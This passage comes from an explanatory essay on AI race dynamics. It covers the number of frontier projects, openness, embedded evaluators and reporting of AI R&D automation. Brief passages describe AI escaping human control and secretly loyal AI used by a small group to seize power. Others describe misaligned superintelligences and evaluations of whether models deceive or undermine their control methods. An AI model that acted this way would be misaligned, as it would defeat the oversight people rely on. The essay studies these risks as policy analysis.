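Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent, which reflects a preference for getting rewards sooner. The first term contains $N$ because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger. The second term comes from the contest for commercial leadership. In it, $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake.

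The minimum is 5 percent a month for two laboratories, about 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. With three laboratories, 7.5 percentage points of the minimum come from the contest. If one rule set the same research share for every laboratory, none could gain a head start, and together they would take into account the whole danger to their businesses. The minimum would then be 0.25 percent a month.

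| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are assumptions or model results, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. He assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability, and set $\kappa$ to produce that split. The second row of the table is therefore an input to the model, and the other rows show what follows if that input and the other assumptions are right.

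If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it, to 3.8 percent, but there is much less to gain. The 69 months also depend on compute doubling every six months. By the end, the laboratories have nearly 3,000 times as much compute, which is why even 0.06 percent is enough to finish.

In this model, each added laboratory brings its own chips. Real companies compete for a limited supply, so extra rivals might speed up a takeoff by less than the table suggests. Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, they may race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in his examples.

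In Gan's model, requiring safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than requiring it and also limiting the pace of development. If every laboratory has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing laboratories put the rest into capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. It falls to 4 percent if a common rule also limits their pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord wouldn't slow the race in his model.

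Restraint by one laboratory doesn't achieve much either. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to being careful.

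This gives a company a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. An equal slowdown would preserve its lead, which gives rivals a reason to be suspicious even if the danger is real.

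### Does racing pay for the leader?

The usual argument for racing is that whoever gets AGI first will dominate, so a country must not let a rival win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in even the likely winner's interest. It first accepts, for the sake of argument, that AGI is coming soon and would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage.

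The winner of an AI race would still face dangers. Racing makes it more likely that AI escapes human control, and a rival that expects to lose might start a war to stop the leader from winning. AI could also help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that now deters a first strike. Making AI do what its developers intend wouldn't remove the dangers of war or misuse. Reducing those dangers requires laws and international agreements, which take time.

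Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need the most advanced AI to study, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is only partly true. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more advanced one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them.

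They then question whether the winner would dominate. A rival could steal the model, train its own AI on the model's answers or sabotage the data centre. An intelligence explosion might give the frontrunner a large lead, but it would also increase the chance that no human controlled the result.

They summarise the choice in a table of payoffs. The numbers below are what one country gets. Where two numbers are given, the first is the payoff as supporters of racing see it and the second is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision.

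| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. With the revised payoffs, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on whether a country can influence its rival's choice. Suppose that racing would make the rival race too, for a payoff of 1. If holding back leaves a probability $p$ that the rival races anyway, its expected payoff is $3(1-p)$, which is higher than 1 as long as $p$ is below two-thirds. The exact threshold means little, because the payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes.

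Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think rivals can be influenced, but they take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. In 2025 they saw little sign of a race between governments, which were investing relatively little in frontier AI. A country that raced because it feared a rival might therefore cause that rival to start racing. There is less reason for reassurance about companies, which were openly racing to automate AI research by late 2026.

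Their preferred alternative is international agreements with inspections and penalties. Countries could also deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far. But if data centres became too secure for sabotage, the only credible threat left might be a missile attack.

### Would merging the projects help?

The models of Gan and of Armstrong and his co-authors suggest fewer projects as an obvious remedy. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, though its aim was to win the race to AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that combining Western countries' efforts would probably be harmful on balance.

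A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies even without a merger. Competition can also encourage care when customers want safer systems or companies examine one another's work for faults.

Merging the Western projects could either ease or intensify a race with China. Combining all Western chips would make the merged project faster than any of the separate ones, and a bigger lead over China might let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also reduce the speed gained by merging.

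It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer separate systems to protect and more government help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without such help, companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing their models. But one enormous project would be a more tempting target, and governments could also help several companies protect themselves.

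Forethought mainly objects that a merger would concentrate power. With no Western rival, the project wouldn't have to sell its best AI to keep up, and few outsiders would have the expertise to expose abuses. Somebody could more easily make its AI secretly loyal to a small group, which might then use the AI to seize power. The government could set up checks on the project, but a later government could remove those checks more easily than a company could remove its competitors.

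This conclusion depends on how large each danger is. The authors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 percent. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might accept more concentration of power if a merger would slow the race. The authors also say they might be wrong about whether governments can regulate several companies well.

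There are options between a single project and an unrestricted race. Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this would limit the lead to about a year. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest that a cautious public project could encourage private ones to be more careful. An international project that included China could also reduce racing between countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might build AGI together.

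### Are several superintelligences safer than one?

The number of projects also affects how many superintelligences there are in the end, though a long enough lead could let the first one disable the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect several to be safer than one. To explain why, they imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If a single superintelligence takes over, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if there are many, about 10 percent of them will be on humanity's side.

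That minority might be enough to protect people. Even unaligned superintelligences could find humans useful as allies, just as small countries can have influence within a coalition. The main danger is a long war that none of the superintelligences could win, in which people might die even though nobody was trying to kill them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, a single superintelligence with a 10 percent chance of being aligned could be safer, but on balance they prefer having several.

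The example works best if the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. If each of ten superintelligences has a 10 percent chance, there is then a 65 percent chance that at least one is aligned. But if every project uses the same training method, and that method has a 10 percent chance of working, either all ten are aligned or none are, so people are no safer than with one superintelligence.

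The comparison also depends on how much harm one hostile superintelligence can do. Suppose each superintelligence independently has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, but a single misaligned one could kill everyone with an engineered disease before the others could stop it. People would then have a 90 percent chance of survival with one superintelligence, but only a 35 percent chance with ten. Having several is safer if the aligned ones can defend people against the misaligned ones.

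The example also assumes that each AI's chance of being aligned stays at 10 percent however many projects there are. If several superintelligences existed because projects had raced to build them, each project would probably have taken less care than it would have without rivals, so each AI's chance of being aligned might be lower than 10 percent.

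## What difference does transparency make?

Transparency can help rivals keep up with the frontrunner or give the rest of the world more warning of a takeoff, depending on the kind of transparency. *Openness* is the extent to which a project's ideas, code and models reach its rivals. It keeps projects closer together and may speed them all up. *Visibility* is how much outsiders, such as governments and auditors, can see of a project's work and its pace. It gives them time to respond without necessarily helping any rival. In late 2026, the leading laboratories let a few auditors see far more than the public can, but they keep many of their best methods secret.

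A company that publishes its training code but not its internal test results is open without being very visible. Letting government inspectors watch every experiment would make a company visible even if it published nothing and so wasn't open.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), similarly separated openness about science and code from openness about capabilities. He thought the two kinds could have opposite effects on whether a government takes over a leading project. If officials can see what the project's AI can do, they know when and where to intervene. But if the code is public, developers in many countries have it, and any one government has less to take over.

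### How ideas reach rivals

| Channel | What rivals get | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and talks | The idea, and sometimes the code | Chips, data and engineering work |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | The methods for building the next one |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Some of the model's abilities | Access to the model |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including what didn't work | The code and data left behind |
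| Theft | Code, plans or the model itself | Chips to run it on |

A project can close the first three channels by publishing nothing and keeping its best model for internal use. Staff moves and theft are harder to prevent. In 2017 Bostrom considered the movement of staff and interns an important way for ideas to spread, along with the papers that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented at conferences.

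Companies had selfish reasons to publish. Researchers want to show other employers how good they are, so a company that forbids publication may struggle to hire the best ones. A company can also profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to extract ore it couldn't reach before. The company can benefit from the method even if its competitors copy it.

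The hiring reason for openness becomes weaker as AI takes over the research, because a company doesn't have to recruit AI systems or let them build a reputation. These systems also won't leave for a competitor. Automation could therefore make a project less open even if nobody chooses secrecy.

### Does openness speed everyone up?

Bostrom thought it plausible that a laboratory would speed up progress by choosing to be more open. Other researchers can then build on its work instead of repeating its experiments. He was less sure that a rule forcing every company to be open would speed up progress, because it might also reduce the reward for discoveries. Suppose a discovery costs $10 million and earns its owner $4 million a month until rivals copy it. If copying takes five months, the company earns $20 million and makes a profit. If the rule cuts this to two months, the company earns only $8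 million, so it might not do the research.

He was more confident that openness would bring projects closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data. More projects would then have AI nearly as good as the best, and no project could easily pull far ahead with a secret method.

But a frontrunner with a small lead can't stop for long without losing it. In Bostrom's example, making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. A project with a year's lead could do the work and still be first. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap stayed the same, a frontrunner that stopped for six months would lose its lead two months before it finished the safety work. A project that is barely ahead could also lose its lead if making its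 AI safe made it much slower.

Openness can also change which project comes first. If each project has to make every discovery itself, large projects are far more likely to succeed. Suppose AGI requires ten discoveries, and a large project has a 90 percent chance of making each one in time while a small project has a 50 percent chance. The large project then has about a 35 percent chance of making all ten, and the small one about 0.1 percent. If nine of the discoveries are public, the large project's chance rises to 90 percent and the small one's to 50 percent.

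Bostrom therefore thought that openness could sometimes make control by a small group more likely. This might happen if chips were already plentiful and a single new algorithm set off the intelligence explosion. In most other cases, he expected openness to make such control less likely. For example, if the explosion needed more chips than a small group could buy, knowing the algorithm wouldn't be enough.

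### When the leading companies "go quiet"

Kokotajlo expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff. They would keep using public research but stop sharing their own discoveries. In his simple model, each project can use all public research plus its own unpublished discoveries, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if it hasn't discovered more than the rest of the world combined.

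Secrets eventually get out through leaks, spies and products that rivals can copy. Kokotajlo argued that a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution wouldn't bring 10 to 100 times as many leaks, because people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. Suppose every discovery takes six months to reach rivals, who can then use it at once. A frontrunner that makes 10 discoveries a year has about 5 that its rivals lack. At 100 a year, it has about 50. For the gap to stay at 5, each discovery would have to reach rivals in about 18 days.

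There is some historical evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought it would be easier to prevent leaks from an AI project than from a whole economy.

He wasn't confident about this, because AI could make spying either easier or harder. Theft could also matter more in an AI takeoff than it did for steam engines or bombs. Someone who stole a model that could do AI research could use it to make new discoveries as well as benefit from its past ones, though they would still need enough chips to run many copies.

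By late 2026 the leading companies still sold access to powerful models but withheld much of what would help others build them. Companies don't publish lists of their secrets, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. When Anthropic's scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, the company credited human research for the gains it could identify. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it wouldn't publish the details because they were "research-sensitive". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of facts too commercially sensitive to share.

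Some developers still release their models' weights, which keeps open one of the main channels for sharing progress. But these developers are some months behind the leaders, so their releases help weaker projects more than they help anyone catch up with a frontrunner that keeps its newest methods secret.

### Could one project accelerate unseen?

A project could probably accelerate for several months without the public noticing. Companies use their best models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. If a project releases a model every four months, a three-month takeoff could begin and end between two releases. Outsiders might notice a new data centre or a large order for chips, but a project improving its software on chips it already owned wouldn't need either.

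Even after a model is released, outsiders can't see everything its developer can do with it. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users can. The figure is rough, but a company could clearly make far more research progress with a million copies of a model than a customer could with one.

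So far, the public has learned about the acceleration largely because companies chose to talk about it. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says the available evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some governments have recently passed transparency laws for advanced AI, but CSET notes that these laws don't focus on signs that AI research is becoming automated.

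A company can also give an accurate figure in a misleading way. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

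The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace as dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of only the public version could easily have thought the models were still some way from it.

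### What Anthropic redacted

Openness and visibility can conflict, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows. The assessment found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data, including forecasts for a future model. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

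METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of what might stop Anthropic from speeding up further. A government would want that analysis to help judge how long the acceleration could last. A rival would want it too, because it might show which obstacles Anthropic had already overcome and how.

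The redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Other experts could have tested METR's interpretation if the evidence had been published, though that might not have resolved the uncertainty.

One way around the conflict is to show the evidence to people who aren't competitors. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz wants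 the US Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but showing the report to a few legislators with security clearance would add much less risk than publishing it.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each let outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

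OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The two embedded evaluation pilots are short and specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

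OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he had spoken of "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for doing this voluntarily. By early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) explains that Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. The public knows about these limits partly because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain them.

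A bigger limitation for warning of a takeoff is that, according to OpenAI, the assessors there have been asked to study alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors might discover that a model is deceptive without measuring how fast OpenAI's research is accelerating. METR did measure this at Anthropic, but the work took eleven weeks, and METR published the results only afterwards. If a takeoff lasted three months, a similar report might come out after it was over.

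Assessors could also carry ideas from one company to another. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that earlier in the year it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This access lets METR compare projects that the companies can't inspect for themselves, but it also gives each company reason to worry that METR's staff will pass on what they learn. OpenAI's protocol includes a secure workplace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should reduce this risk.

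### What should companies have to report?

Regular reports could give faster warning than occasional investigations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed measures for tracking how much AI research has become automated. It argued that standard tests of ability are not enough, because a model that scores well might still do little real research. The tests also can't show whether automation is speeding up capabilities more than safety, or whether people can still oversee the work.

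A larger group made the case to governments in September in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Alan Chan is the lead author, and his co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They estimate that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

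They want leading AI companies to report:

- how much of their AI research and development is automated
- how fast their AI is improving
- how they divide their research spending
- whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions

They also want auditors inside the companies to check whether the reports are true. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that the authors consider such an explosion far from certain, because a shortage of compute or slow training runs might prevent it. But they warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close".

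How often companies report would matter as much as what they report. Suppose a company reports every three months and takes another month to prepare each report. If its research accelerates sharply just after a reporting period ends, officials won't find out for four months. In a six-month takeoff, that would leave them two months to act. A weekly report that took a day to prepare would leave them nearly the whole six months, if they recognised the danger at once.

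Some of these figures reveal much less than others. A rival that learns that AI does 26 percent of Anthropic's research still doesn't know how to automate its own. OpenAI recently released data on how its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. This too can show the pace of progress without revealing the methods behind it. A detailed breakdown of research spending would reveal more, because rivals could see which approaches a company thought worth funding.

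Even figures that reveal no methods can affect a race. A company that learns its rival has doubled its pace might hurry to catch up, and in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, risk was lowest when no team knew its own capability or its rivals'. Confidential reports to a government would avoid some of this, but they wouldn't reassure other countries. GovAI researchers warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict.

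### Total transparency in "AI 2040"

Kokotajlo once expected the leading companies to become secretive, and he now wants governments to prevent that. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that he and his colleagues recommend rather than predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan as a verified deal between the two countries that would gain time by prohibiting rapid intelligence explosions and would require "total research transparency". In his conversation with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo contrasts this transparency with projects "hoarding their secrets" for competitive reasons.

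Publishing all research would make projects more open and more visible. It would also reduce the reward for racing, because rivals would soon have any discovery a project made. Without the agreed slowdown, openness on this scale could speed everyone up and leave no project with enough of a lead to pause. The plan tries to avoid Bostrom's problem by having all the projects slow down together.

The weak point is cheating. A project that secretly kept its discoveries would have everyone else's as well as its own, just like the frontrunner in Kokotajlo's earlier model. Suppose $n$ equal projects never make the same discovery, and all but one of them publish everything. The lead that the cheat gains in each year of cheating, measured by how long the others need to make as many discoveries as it has hidden, is

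$$\frac{1}{n-1} \text{ years}$$

With two projects, the cheat gains a year's lead every year, and with ten it gains about 41 days. Openness therefore protects better against a secretive project when many others are sharing. Inspectors are still needed, because even a 41-day lead could be decisive if the cheat was also breaking the speed limit.

The plan has other drawbacks. AI companies would lose some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up part of its lead over China. Some advantages would remain after publication, such as huge collections of training tasks or software written for one type of chip. Somebody might also publish an algorithm so efficient that a small group could build dangerous AI without a data centre large enough for inspectors to notice.

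Kokotajlo doesn't think modest transparency rules would be enough. The scenario includes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, and he told Lawfare that such reforms are good but leave the companies racing. He may also regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should start with serious rules at home, which would make a deal more likely.

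### Few or many projects, closed or open

The table combines the effects of openness and the number of projects. "Few" means two or three strong projects, and "many" means ten or more, with several close to the front. Closed projects keep their discoveries and best models to themselves, while open ones share them promptly. The table assumes no auditors or compulsory reports, so outsiders learn only from what projects publish, sell or leak. Good auditing would give more warning in the closed column without helping rivals catch up. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, not measurements.

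| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **Few projects** | **One pulling away:** most likely. Gaps tend to be long, and rivals can't easily copy the frontrunner. **Warning:** very little. The first clear sign might be a finished system. | **One pulling away:** fairly unlikely, unless one project has far more chips or a takeoff is over before rivals can copy its methods. **Warning:** good on methods and released models, but there are few projects to compare. |
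| **Many projects** | **One pulling away:** possible, especially if a secret discovery starts a takeoff shorter than the gap to the next project. **Warning:** patchy. More projects mean more leaks and releases, but the frontrunner may still be hidden. | **One pulling away:** least likely. If one accelerates, many probably will. **Warning:** the most evidence, but perhaps little time to use it, because all the projects may be moving fast and none can safely pause alone. |
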